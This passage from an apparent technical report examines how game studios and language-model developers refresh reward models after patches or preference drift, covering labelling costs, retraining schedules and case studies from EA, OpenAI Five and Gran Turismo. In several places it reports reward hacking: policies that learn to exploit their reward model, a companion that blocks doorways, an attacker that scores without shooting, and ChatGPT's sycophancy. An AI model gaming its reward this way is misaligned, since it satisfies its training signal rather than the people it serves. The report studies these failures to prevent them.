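2. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on the comparisons, starting from the same base model every time.
3. They trained the policy on that reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO.

The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. Every configuration ran for four rounds with eight random seeds, except one with four seeds. The researchers also used the reference model to evaluate the results on 2,000 instructions kept out of training. They varied three choices.

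| Choice | Options | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The latest round, a sample from all rounds, or everything pooled | Everything pooled |
| Which reward model to use | The latest, the average score of all rounds' models, their lowest score, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Where to restart the policy | The latest policy, a point partway back, or the original policy | The original policy |

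Pooling the data did best from the second round on. In the first round, the reference score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. After four rounds, the score stayed positive with all three ways of handling the data, as long as the policy restarted from its original state.

Much of pooling's advantage probably came from having more data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons to learn from, while the other two had 1,000 each. The model trained on 1,000 comparisons sampled from all rounds did only slightly better than the one trained on the latest 1,000. A studio has already paid for the old comparisons, so the extra cost of pooling is computing. Over four rounds, pooling means training on 10,000 comparisons in total instead of 4,000.

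Reusing old reward models worked less well than reusing old comparisons. With 70 million parameters, averaging the models' scores or weights was not much better than using the latest model alone. By the fourth round with 160 million parameters, taking the average or the lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling the comparisons. That might help a studio that has kept its old reward models but lost the comparisons, although it would have to run all of the models during training.

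Continuing from the latest policy worked badly. Once a policy had learned to exploit its reward model, better reward models in later rounds did not fix it, and its average reference score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting partway back gave steady improvement but did not fix the worst runs. So if a companion has learned to block doorways, the studio should probably retrain the version 1.0 policy on the corrected reward instead of trying to train the habit away. Doing so would also lose any useful skills the companion has learned since then.

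Gains faded after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds, whichever options the researchers chose. So a new reward model still needs a retraining test and a limit on how far the policy may move.

These models are very small by current standards, and the ranking of the options already shifted somewhat between the two sizes of reward model. The simulated labels are a bigger limitation, because the reference model applied the same standard in every round. Every old label was therefore still correct, which made pooling safe. The instructions also came from the same collection each time, so the study covers policy shift but none of the other changes a studio faces.

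### When the old comparisons are wrong

After preference drift, some old labels are wrong. Suppose 73% of playtesters used to prefer a clip of healing to a clip of treasure hunting, and now only 27% do. If the studio pools 1,000 old comparisons of these clips with 250 new ones, healing is still preferred in 64% of the pool, and a reward model trained on it will rank healing first until the new comparisons outnumber the old.

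Contradictory labels can also teach a reward model to rely on irrelevant cues such as text formatting. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models for language models, describes this happening in early experiments that mixed pairs with opposite preferences. Even without drift, pooling data may not help much. In the same project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting data brought almost no improvement.

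Before pooling, the studio can show playtesters a sample of the old pairs again. If answers about healing have reversed much more often than chance would explain and answers about treasure haven't, the studio can discard the old comparisons that depend on healing and keep the rest.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, automate a version of this idea. Their starting point is that drift is usually partial. For example, someone who begins to want detailed answers instead of short ones still wants them to be true. Their system has several candidate responses to each request, shows the person one of them and learns only how the person rates that one. It picks the response with the highest value of

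μ + γ · ε · σ

Here μ is the rating a small neural network predicts for a response, σ is the network's uncertainty about that response, ε is a running average of its recent errors for this person, and γ is a constant. While predictions are accurate, ε is small and the system shows the response with the highest μ. When errors jump, it tries responses with higher σ.

The uncertainty comes from a matrix, A⁻¹, and a list of numbers, g, which represents the person and the response together:

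σ = √(gᵀA⁻¹g)

In the standard method, every rating shrinks the uncertainty in the direction of g, and nothing ever restores it. After drift, the network stays confident exactly where it has become wrong. PEARL adds an update for any error larger than the person's running average:

A⁻¹ ← A⁻¹ + η · error² · ggᵀ

This restores uncertainty only along g, up to the level the network had before it saw any data. The constant η sets the strength. A surprising rating of a long answer therefore makes the system less sure about length but not about accuracy.

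The main test used ratings that 1,500 people gave to responses from 21 language models. After some initial training, the researchers inverted the ratings from a fraction of these people. The scores below are average ratings of the chosen responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data. Each score is averaged over 20 runs.

| People with inverted ratings | PEARL | PEARL without restored uncertainty | Always the predicted favourite | Model never updated | Random choice |
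|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | not given | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

When 75% of people's preferences were inverted, a model that was never updated did worse than choosing at random. When nobody's preferences changed, PEARL's small deficit was not statistically significant. Forgetting everything equally was less effective. With 50% of people's preferences inverted, keeping only a window of recent ratings scored 0.560 at best, discounting all old evidence scored 0.581 or 0.614 depending on the rate, and wiping the uncertainty matrix whenever errors grew scored 0.621.

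The method is motivated by people who change in some respects, but the experiment inverted every rating from the affected people, so it doesn't quite test that idea. The gains also took time. After one pass with 50% inverted, PEARL's lead over always showing the predicted favourite was not significant, and with 25% inverted it was behind. When the ratings changed gradually over the first three passes, restoring uncertainty added only 0.2 percentage points by the end, though PEARL as a whole still led the predicted-favourite rule by 3.6 points. The system chooses among finished responses, so nobody yet knows whether selective forgetting would help a reward model that trains a policy.

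### What a new round costs

Labels are usually the largest cost, and published prices differ widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* puts a human comparison at $0.10 to $0.70, using a team of fewer than 20 trained annotators who had help from language models. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites an older estimate of $0.50 to $1.00. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) divided the cost of a 2022 project, at least $60,000, by its 39,000 to 45,000 examples, which gives a minimum of about $1.33 to $1.54 per example. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rough figure of $2 to $5.

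| Source | One comparison by a person | One comparison by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | $0.10–$0.70 | Often 10 to 100 times cheaper |
| *Balancing the Budget* | $0.50–$1.00 | $0.001–$0.01 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30–$1.55 | $0.01–$0.02 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | $2–$5 | About a tenth of the human price |

The guide suggests 100,000 to 500,000 pairs for a language reward model, which would cost between $200,000 and $2.5 million at the guide's prices. A studio that needs 5,000 comparisons at $2 each would pay $10,000.

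Labels from a language model cost less than human labels. Banerjee and colleagues spent equal budgets on human and synthetic comparisons and trained three language models directly on them, without a separate reward model. Synthetic data brought most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars. Human data became competitive on helpfulness only at $13,000, where it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models. It never caught up on summaries. Splitting a $13,000 budget between the two sources generally did worse than using the better source alone. A language model judged the results, which may have favoured the synthetic data, although it agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other.

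Language models can label data cheaply, but their labels are least suitable when preferences have changed, which is when new labels are most needed. If a game's players have grown tired of healing, a model's labels can't reflect that unless someone gives it the information. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, language models without human help matched the project's human-checked labels on 75% of objective questions but only 63% of subjective ones. With human guidance and similar human-labelled examples, they matched 93% and 84%. A studio could therefore pay for a small set of current human labels and use them to guide a language model in labelling a much larger set.

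Training the reward model costs much less than labeling the data. *Balancing the Budget* reports that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a graphics processor that rented for $1.75 an hour. At the prices it cites, human labels for those examples would cost $5,000 to $10,000. Large projects need far more hardware. The Skywork developers, for example, used 64 high-end processors for each of their models.

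Retraining the policy takes longer. One run of all four rounds took Wolf and colleagues about 35 hours on a single Nvidia A100 processor, or roughly nine hours a round, for a policy hundreds of times smaller than the largest language models. Scoring that run's outputs with the reference model took another 18 hours, and this evaluation time is easy to leave out of a budget. A studio has no reference model, so it would have to pay playtesters to compare the results. At $2 each, 150 comparisons would cost $300.

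Retraining more often takes more computing. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) describe training new models from scratch on all the data at short intervals as "computationally onerous". They instead adjust the reward model and the policy slightly after every 64 comparisons. Earlier versions of this approach collapsed after a while, which they prevented by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. They continue training from the latest version of the policy, an approach that failed in the study by Wolf and colleagues. The results may differ because new comparisons arrive before the policy has had long to exploit any one version of the reward model.

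Collecting labels and retraining also take time. The Skywork team produced 2,000 to 3,000 human labels a week, and the whole effort took about nine months. At that pace, 5,000 comparisons would take around two weeks, before any training or testing. If the studio ships a patch every month, the new reward model may be in use for only a week or so before the game changes again. Until the new model is ready, players have the worse companion, and if the companion is still training, its behaviour moves away from the clips that playtesters are judging.

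### When testing first is worth the money

The following figures are illustrative. After an update, the old reward model has a 20% chance of no longer working. A check costs $960, for 480 comparisons at $2 each. It catches 80% of failures and gives a false alarm for 5% of models that still work. Relabelling and retraining costs $10,000, and a failure missed before release costs $50,000 in lost players and emergency fixes.

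Reusing the old model without a check costs 0.2 × $50,000 = $10,000 on average. Retraining after every update also costs $10,000. Testing first and retraining only after a failed check costs

960 + 0.2 × (0.8 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 50,000) + 0.8 × (0.05 × 10,000) = $4,960

The middle term covers failures, most of which lead to retraining while the rest go unnoticed. The last term is the cost of retraining sound models after false alarms.

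If p is the chance that the old model fails, testing it first costs 1,460 + 17,500p on average, and reusing it without testing costs 50,000p.

| Chance that the old model fails | Reuse without testing | Always retrain | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,000 | $10,000 | $1,810 |
| 5% | $2,500 | $10,000 | $2,335 |
| 20% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $4,960 |
| 40% | $20,000 | $10,000 | $8,460 |
| 60% | $30,000 | $10,000 | $11,960 |

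Testing the old model before retraining is cheapest when its chance of failure is between about 4.5% and 49%. Below that range, perhaps after a change to a few wall textures, the test costs more than it saves. Above it, for instance after a redesign of every character, the studio will probably have to retrain anyway, so it can retrain without testing. The studio can estimate the chance from its records of how often the old model failed after similar patches.

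The assumption that the check catches 80% of failures is optimistic, because an accuracy check can miss a blocked doorway that the reward model overrates. But at a 20% chance of failure, testing first would still cost less on average than either alternative, at $8,160, even if the check caught only 40% of failures. The studio could also spend up to $6,000 on a check as reliable as the one assumed here, enough to include a retraining test.

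The size of the possible loss matters more. If an unnoticed failure cost $500,000, testing first would cost $22,960 on average because it would miss some failures, and the studio should either retrain every time or pay for a much more sensitive test. These figures assume that retraining works. If 5% of new reward models also failed unnoticed, then with the earlier, smaller loss, always retraining would cost $12,500 and testing first $5,460, since testing first leads to retraining only one time in five.

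### Choosing which comparisons to collect

A label adds little if the reward model could already predict it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the information a label gives about the gap between two scores is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability that one option is preferred to the other. This is 0.25 when the scores are equal and 0.045 when they are 3 points apart, so a label on the second pair gives less than a fifth as much information. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bases its selection method on this intuition and has people label pairs with nearly equal scores.

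The rule misses errors where the reward model scores two clips far apart. If the model scores a blocked doorway 3 points above a healing, the pair looks settled and playtesters never see it. The rule can also waste labels on near-ties, since two clips may have similar scores because they are equally good. The studio needs a measure of how little the model knows, such as disagreement within an ensemble. It also needs labels for some pairs chosen for their high scores or at random, in case the whole ensemble is wrong.

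Asghari and colleagues used an ensemble in this way. For each batch of prompts, their policy generated candidate responses, and they used the reward model's uncertainty to choose which two to compare. A 9-billion-parameter language model trained this way on fewer than 20,000 comparisons matched one given standard training on 200,000. This tenfold reduction overstates the benefit of choosing pairs well, because the system also collected fresh responses and continuously updated the policy and the reward model. A larger reward model supplied all the labels.

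*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. It compared active selection with random pairs from the current policy, using four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection improved win rates little or not at all and made each cycle about 20 times slower. It did protect one model, Gemma-2B, whose general abilities sometimes collapsed with random pairs. The result is narrow because the researchers tested only one selection rule, which took the prompts with the most unpredictable responses and then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. That is nearly the opposite of asking about near-ties. The labels also came from language models, and the extra computing would be easier to justify if each label cost a dollar or more of a person's time.

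Random pairs from current play are therefore a sensible default, unless the studio has a specific reason to choose others, such as a new troll or a cluster of clips on which the ensemble disagrees. Choosing which pairs to label is a different problem from choosing the dynamics under which an expert gives demonstrations, where a poor choice can leave the reward undetermined no matter how many demonstrations are recorded.

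The studio also has to decide how much of its labelling budget to spend on clips of bad behaviour. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) argues for reducing uncertainty about the states that the best policy would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, so the method looks for uncertain states that lead easily to states that currently look valuable. But the method is designed for learning from a fixed log of past behaviour, whereas a policy that starts from scratch in a game plays badly for its first hours and needs useful scores then too. In McKinney and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained mostly on clips of good running were poor at teaching new policies to run.

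A small simulation by Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy shows another danger of collecting ratings only for what the model already scores highly. Ten users each had the same ten options at every step, and the researchers reversed all the users' preferences after the initial training. A system that always picked the option it predicted would rate highest kept choosing the one that had become the worst. It received low ratings for that option but learned nothing about the other nine, and scored 0.711, below the 0.776 from picking at random. PEARL scored 0.848. A studio that shows playtesters only the companion's best-scoring clips could get stuck in the same way.

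The studio should compare bad clips with slightly less bad ones as well as with excellent ones. Almost any reward model ranks a bad clip below an excellent one, but a policy early in training needs a reward model that also ranks two clumsy attempts correctly. Suitable clips are easy to produce if the studio has saved copies of the policy from early in training and can run them in the new version. As an illustration, 1,000 new comparisons could consist of 400 chosen at random from current play, 200 from new content, 200 from clips with high scores or ensemble disagreement, and 200 from these early policies. The studio should keep some of the random 400 out of training so that it can test the new reward model on fair pairs.

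## How game studios deal with it

Game developers can avoid collecting new comparisons by writing the reward themselves. When the game changes, they adjust a few numbers in the formula and train a new policy. In seven papers published between 2021 and 2026 by teams at Electronic Arts (EA), Sony AI and OpenAI, nobody reused a learned reward model from one version of a game in the next. Five of the seven come from EA, so they are better evidence about one large publisher than about the industry.

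### How often a game changes

Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) write in *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a game in development can change every day. New assets, mechanics or rules may force developers to train the same agent from scratch several times. The changes continue after release, for instance when the studio patches an exploit that players have found.

*Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2023) describes training policies to fly helicopters in the shooter Battlefield 2042 and to move in zero gravity in the horror game Dead Space, so that automated testers could reach more of each game. EA already had scripted test bots, but designers kept changing the numbers that governed flight, and nobody had time to update the script. These constant changes were one reason for using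 reinforcement learning, because a policy can relearn the controls by practising.

One of the main difficulties for Gillberg and colleagues was that the game kept changing. They found it virtually impossible to train on the code that everyone else was editing. They advise teams to copy the most stable version of the game and accept updates only once training works. Even then, they think a policy trained early will almost certainly need retraining, perhaps with new observations and rewards. They gave the policy positions and speeds instead of images, partly because new textures would have disrupted a policy that relied on images.

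Their reward for each step was a weighted sum:

r = α/d + βφ + γδ + ψ (on arrival)

Here d is the distance from the straight line between two waypoints, φ measures how directly the agent faces the next waypoint, and δ is how much closer it has come since the last step. The last term adds a reward when the agent arrives. The developers chose the four weights, including γ, which is not a discount factor here. Helicopters also lost points for flying sideways or upside down, but otherwise the two games used largely the same reward.

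The formula has no term for throttle or engine strength, so it keeps its meaning when designers retune the flight physics. The δ term closely resembles potential-based shaping, with closeness to the waypoint as the potential. It avoids the two-door problem because the game recalculates it from where the helicopter actually ends up.

The team also briefly tried the imitation method GAIL, whose discriminator supplies a learned reward during training. This is the closest any of the seven papers comes to using a learned reward in a commercial game. Demonstrations were hard to record because the helicopters were still too difficult to control, and the researchers warned that any change to the game would make existing recordings obsolete. This warning may be too pessimistic for a state-only reward, but recordings by people who can barely control the helicopters are poor evidence of how to fly well.

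### OpenAI Five and the cost of the policy

The reward used to train OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019, is an early example of one that outlasted many changes to a game. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the team wrote the reward at the start of the project, using its knowledge of the game, and made only minor tweaks when the game's version changed.

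The reward gave 5 points for winning, 6 for destroying an enemy barracks and 0.006 for each unit of gold, and took away 1 when a hero died. Gold, deaths and buildings existed in every version, so these terms kept their meaning, but a patch could still change the balance between them. For example, landing the final blow on an enemy unit earned gold and experience, so the team subtracted 0.16 to bring the total to about 0.4. If a patch had added 20 gold to each of those kills, the total would have risen by 0.12, and the team could have restored it by subtracting 0.28 instead of 0.16.

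The policy was much harder to update. It was a neural network that grew to about 159 million parameters, and its inputs and outputs depended on the game's items, abilities and actions. The team changed the game version, the inputs or the network about every two weeks. To avoid restarting training each time, they developed a set of methods they called surgery.

The simplest case is a new input, such as a timer showing when a certain monster will return. Suppose a layer of the network computes y = Wx from its old inputs x. The team widened the weight matrix with zeros:

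Ŵ = [W 0]

The weights on the new inputs start at zero, so the policy plays exactly as before. Further training moves those weights away from zero if the inputs are useful. The team gave new units inside the network random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, which also left the policy's behaviour unchanged at first.

A new action or rule changes the game, so the team phased it in whenever possible, raising the share of training games that used it from 0% to 100%. If the policy's skill fell, they went back and raised the share more slowly. They had learned to do this from buyback, an action that lets a player pay to revive a dead hero. When they gave the policy control of buyback all at once, it used the action worse than the old script had, then adapted its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused it.

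New Dota 2 versions often needed less care because the old policy played well enough to adapt. Removing inputs from the network was harder because the tools could not delete them, so the team kept some obsolete inputs and fixed them at constant values.

The team trained a second policy from scratch on the final version to find out how much time and computing surgery had saved. This took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The original took ten months and about 770 petaflop/s-days. The team roughly estimated that starting again in place of each of about twenty major surgeries would have taken 40 months. Restarting would also have ruled out switching to a new Dota 2 version eight days before the championship match.

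However, repeated surgery seems to have left the original policy weaker than training from scratch would have, since the second policy won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

A studio could also use the zero-weight method on a learned reward model. The model would then accept a troll as input without changing any old score, but that input would have no effect until new comparisons showed what players think of trolls.

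### Retraining a goalkeeper overnight

EA has recently trained much narrower policies, so it can start again more often. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that replaced only the rules that decide where the goalkeeper stands in EA Sports FC 25.

A professional goalkeeper helped write the reward. The team recreated situations from real training sessions, asked how a keeper would act in each, and turned the answers into a formula. The policy earns points for saves and for playing near the middle line, and loses points for jittery movement. The last two terms are there because the agent, unlike a human keeper, never gets tired and would otherwise rush about to save more shots. The formula stayed the same throughout the main training, while the situations became more difficult.

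Standard SAC training took four days to match the old hand-coded goalkeeper. The improved method took 18 to 24 hours, plus 3 to 6 hours for each later correction. For the same game, the broader EA paper gives about 12 hours for training and 2 to 4 hours for each correction. EA wanted a developer to be able to start training at the end of one workday and have a new goalkeeper the next.

In an automated test of 2,000 shots, the new goalkeeper saved 73.5% and the old one 65.6%. Against an experienced human player, the new one saved 54.1% and the old one 48.3%, a gap that could be due to chance in a trial of 400 games. The player found the new goalkeeper's movement much more realistic. EA has since used the method in the latest release of the series.

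When testers find a situation the goalkeeper handles badly, the developers build a training scenario from it. They then have new, untrained networks practise only that scenario. To preserve older skills, they draw half of each training batch from the replay buffer, which stores steps from earlier training. Afterwards they add the new steps to the buffer.

Sestini and colleagues made three such corrections in sequence. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the goalkeeper succeeded.

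| Test | Before corrections | After the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training scenarios | 90.0 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 88.6 |
| Failed scenario 1 | 28.4 | 77.6 | 70.4 | 69.0 |
| Failed scenario 2 | 13.8 | 0.1 | 60.4 | 49.2 |
| Failed scenario 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 14.0 |

Each correction improved its own scenario, and the last result is close to the best the researchers expected for scenario 3, which is very hard. But after the first correction, the goalkeeper lost what little success it had in scenario 2, and later corrections undid part of the earlier ones. A studio that keeps making corrections will eventually be better off retraining fully.

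The developers also keep a set of 344 automatic tests, each with a starting situation and conditions for acceptable behaviour. They add a test whenever a tester finds a new problem. The new goalkeeper passed 91.5% of the tests and the old one 94.0%, but the original tests had been written for the old one. The tests remain in use when a policy is replaced and don't depend on the reward, so they can serve as the independent measure that a retraining test requires.

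The replay buffer may not stay useful as long. Each stored step contains a situation, an action, the reward and the situation that followed. The experiment corrected the goalkeeper in an unchanged game, so the stored steps were still accurate. A studio that changes the reward weights can recalculate the stored rewards, but if a patch changes how the ball flies, the stored outcomes are wrong and only new play can replace them.

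### Searching for exploits after every change

The goalie in the ice hockey game NHL 26 is hand-coded, and playtesters have to search it for weaknesses again whenever the game changes. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this search by training an attacking player to score.

The attacker earns a reward for each goal and smaller ones for bringing the puck closer to the net and for taking shots that are promising by the game's own formula. With this reward alone, 20 separate training runs produced only two ways to score. The researchers therefore change the reward after each run. They record the type and average position of the trained policy's scoring shots, and the next policy earns nothing for the same type of shot within two metres of that position.

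One search ran for ten rounds in 14 hours on one computer, and another ran for 30 rounds in 48 hours. In the longer search, the first ten rounds all produced usable strategies, but 11 of the next 20 did not. When the team first showed its results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that playtesters had found in sessions lasting hours. The researchers had used an outdated version of the game in which those exploits still worked.

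Even this simple reward had a gap. The program originally recorded a strategy only when the attacker took a shot, and the attacker learned to score without shooting.

A new search can't confirm that a fix worked, because training involves chance. Two searches of the same version found partly different strategies, so a second search may miss an exploit that still works. The studio can't rely on the old attacker either, because a slight change in the goalie's behaviour may make the attacker fail even though the exploit remains. Playtesters therefore have to re-enact the strategy themselves. A retraining test of a learned reward has the same limitation. The reward may still favour blocking a doorway even if five new companions never do it.

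The list of known strategies carries over easily from one version to the next because it contains only shot types and positions. Playtesters can also add strategies by hand, including exploits that the studio has not yet fixed. But the studio should remove an exploit from the list after fixing it. Otherwise the attacker earns nothing for using it, and the search is unlikely to find it if a later patch brings it back.

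### Retuning the weights with a language model

A hand-written reward still needs someone to set its weights, and weights that worked well can stop working when the game changes. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 language model set the weights. The agent's task was to drive a car around a track as fast as possible without leaving it. The reward had four features: speed, leaving the road, position across the road and alignment with the track.

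In each round, the language model proposed weights, the researchers trained a policy with them, and the model received a summary of the results before proposing new ones. A human expert did the same job from the same kind of summary, and neither saw any video. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the car completed a lap.

| Round | Language model | Human expert | Expert's weight for leaving the road |
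|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.4 | 0.0 | −1 |
| 1 | 73.6 | 13.6 | −1 |
| 2 | 62.0 | 66.0 | −10 |
| 3 | 72.4 | 86.8 | −20 |
| 4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | −50 |
| 5 | 80.4 | 26.0 | −100 |

The language model made most of its progress in one round. The expert took longer but reached a higher peak, then doubled the penalty for leaving the road and lost most of the gain. Just over half of the attempts in that round ran out of time, perhaps because the heavy penalty made the car drive too cautiously. Chance may also have contributed, since the success rates of the five training runs had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. A studio that stores the weights from every round can go back to the best ones.

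Afonso and colleagues present the method as a way to retune rewards when a game changes, but they used the same track and car physics in every round. The experiment shows that a language model can find reasonable weights starting from poor ones, which would be useful after a patch. It doesn't show how much retuning a patch requires, or whether starting from the old weights helps.

GT Sophy, Sony's racing agent for Gran Turismo 7, has a reward with eight terms, including progress along the track, overtaking and several penalties for collisions and bad driving. Experts developed the reward over a long period. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes both the features and the weights, starting from a one-sentence goal about winning races fairly.

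In each of four rounds, the language model wrote ten reward functions as code, and a filter selected five for training. A second model, which could process video, compared the five trained drivers in pairs, and the Bradley–Terry formula turned its choices into a ranking. A person then commented on the best driver, and the language model used the comments to revise the reward. The second model's choices matched those of human judges 74% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 79% of the time.

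The researchers ran the whole process ten times. All ten final drivers kept their collisions and time off the track within limits based on GT Sophy's driving, and three finished higher on average than GT Sophy. Without the human comments, only three of ten stayed within the limits and one beat GT Sophy.

Training one GT Sophy agent takes about ten days on a high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Each search trained 20 agents for a fifth of that time and a final one for the full time, a total of about 50 days on the same equipment, which would be hard to justify after every patch. The experiment also used one car and one track in an unchanged game, so it provides no more direct evidence about patches than the study by Afonso and colleagues.

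It does suggest that weights deserve more attention than features. Nearly all the generated rewards included progress, collisions, track limits and smooth driving. By changing only the weights, Ma and colleagues could make almost any of them correlate nearly perfectly with the best one. They adjusted two poor rewards this way and retrained drivers on them. One improved, while the other finished higher but collided more often, so near-perfect correlation with a good reward did not guarantee equally good driving.

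Their filter also offers a way to reuse old comparisons without keeping a learned reward model. It scores a proposed reward function by how many stored comparisons it predicts correctly:

alignment = (2 × correct predictions − comparisons) / comparisons

Getting 75 out of 100 correct gives an alignment of 0.5, and guessing gives about 0. The filter needed about 100 comparisons before it was clearly better than chance at predicting which reward would train the better driver. The main experiment collected ten per round, so it probably gained little from the filter. A studio with hundreds of stored comparisons could use them to reject bad weights before training overnight, as long as players' preferences haven't changed.

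### Recording new demonstrations

Some studio tools don't use a reward formula. Afonso and colleagues describe a 2023 method for checking game designs, in which a policy learns by imitating a designer's recorded play. If the agent does something the designer doesn't want, the designer records a correct example and adds it to the training data. This requires no knowledge of reinforcement learning, but developers still have to notice and correct each problem themselves.

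The method suits testing better than it suits characters in a finished game. A test agent only has to work in the current version, so a designer who has just moved a ledge can record a few new jumps, check that the level still works and then throw the recordings away. Sestini and colleagues note that creating characters for a finished game by direct imitation usually takes a large set of recordings, which is hard to collect while the game is still changing.

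Inverse reinforcement learning can work with fewer demonstrations, but it is reportedly often too unstable to rely on in production. DE-AIRL worked with 10 to 20 demonstrations in a dungeon game, but these came from programs rather than designers.

### Keep the features, retune the weights, retrain the policy

In each of these projects, developers describe the goal with a few features that the game can measure, keep those features from version to version, adjust their weights when behaviour goes wrong, and devote most of the computing to the policy.

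| Game and task | What the reward measures | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Battlefield 6, soldiers' movement | Distance to the target, collisions | About 2 hours |
| FC 25, goalkeeper's position | Saves, position, smooth movement | 12–24 hours, or 2–6 for a correction |
| NHL 26, search for exploits | Goals, puck position, quality of shots | 14 hours for ten rounds |
| Gran Turismo 7, racing | Progress, overtaking, collisions, track limits | About 10 days |
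| Dota 2, full matches | Winning, gold, deaths, buildings and others | About 2 months from scratch |

The features stay accurate after a patch because the game's own code calculates them. When a patch makes a helicopter heavier, the code still computes the distance to the waypoint correctly. A neural reward model has to infer such things from examples. A person can also read a hand-written formula and see which term a patch affects.

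Short training times matter just as much. If a new policy trains overnight, a developer can try a new weight, check the result the next morning and try again. The Battlefield 6 team cut training to two hours, partly by limiting the policy to movement and leaving aiming and shooting to existing code. Sestini and colleagues recommend dividing behaviour this way because a patch may then require retraining only one small policy.

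The evidence for this pattern comes from practical experience, not controlled comparison. None of the seven papers compares how well the old weights, new weights and a learned reward perform after a particular patch. The studios may also have chosen tasks that suit formulas, since saves, goals and lap times are easy to measure.

### When a learned reward is worth its upkeep

A learned reward makes most sense when people can recognise good behaviour but can't say what to measure. Sestini and colleagues say qualities such as believability are difficult to turn into a formula, and they consider it an open question whether designers should give feedback through demonstrations, comparisons or reward terms. But the goalkeeper shows that a studio should try a formula first. Three hand-written reward terms and advice from a professional produced a goalkeeper that playtesters found more human, although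 human-like movement might seem to require comparisons.

The dungeon companion is a harder case because there is no obvious formula for good company. If playtesters still prefer an older version after several rounds of retuning, and can't explain why in terms the game can measure, comparisons may be worth the money.

The yearly cost also depends on how often the game changes. In the earlier cost example, the test-first approach cost about $5,000 per update on average, including losses from missed failures. A studio with monthly updates would pay about $60,000 a year. A studio with two large updates a year would pay about $10,000 and could use each reward model for months. The cost is also easier to justify if one reward model can train several companions, or if the game is finished and only its policies are still improving.

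A studio can also learn only the weights. It would choose features that the game measures, such as health saved, treasure left and seconds spent blocking a doorway, and use the Bradley–Terry formula to fit their weights to playtesters' comparisons. Four or five weights need far fewer comparisons than a neural network, and the studio can refit them after a change in taste without changing the features. If playtesters' choices still don't fit, the studio can watch the clips that the formula gets wrong and look for a missing feature. A small neural network could then correct the remaining errors, and only that network would need the full set of tests after each patch.

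## How developers of language models deal with it

Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a pleasant conversation, so developers of language models can't simply write the reward by hand as game studios do. They depend on learned reward models instead. The developers that have described their methods replace these models often, but keep using the comparisons they trained them on for much longer. Much of the detailed evidence comes from one company, Meta.

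### What counts as a new version

A new version of a model may be built on a new base model. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its coding model Composer 2.5 on the same base as Composer 2, but announced that it was also training a much larger model from scratch. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, using a reward model built on a different base from the policy's was enough to spoil training.

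The prompts, languages and actions can also change. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger gained the ability to draw pictures on request and, one version later, to send them unasked. Meta had to collect comparisons about when a picture was welcome, because its earlier labels didn't cover that.

People sometimes start using the same software differently. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier.

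Finally, the developer can change the rules. If a company decides that its assistant should answer medical questions it used to refuse, many stored comparisons will favour the wrong response. This has the same effect on the labels as preference drift, but the company knows the date of the change.

### Refresh schedules from 2019 to 2024

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early schedule for retraining a reward model within a single training run. The researchers trained the reward model before the run and retrained it 19 times during it, each time with a new output layer and one pass through all the labels so far. They collected three-quarters of the additional labels in the first half of the run. Labels collected during the run mattered for summarisation but not for simpler changes of style.

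About once a week, Anthropic repeated the whole cycle that Wolf and colleagues later simulated, as Bai, Jones and colleagues describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Anthropic trained each new reward model on old and new comparisons together. Because a trained policy tends to give less varied answers, Anthropic showed labellers answers from several snapshots of it at once.

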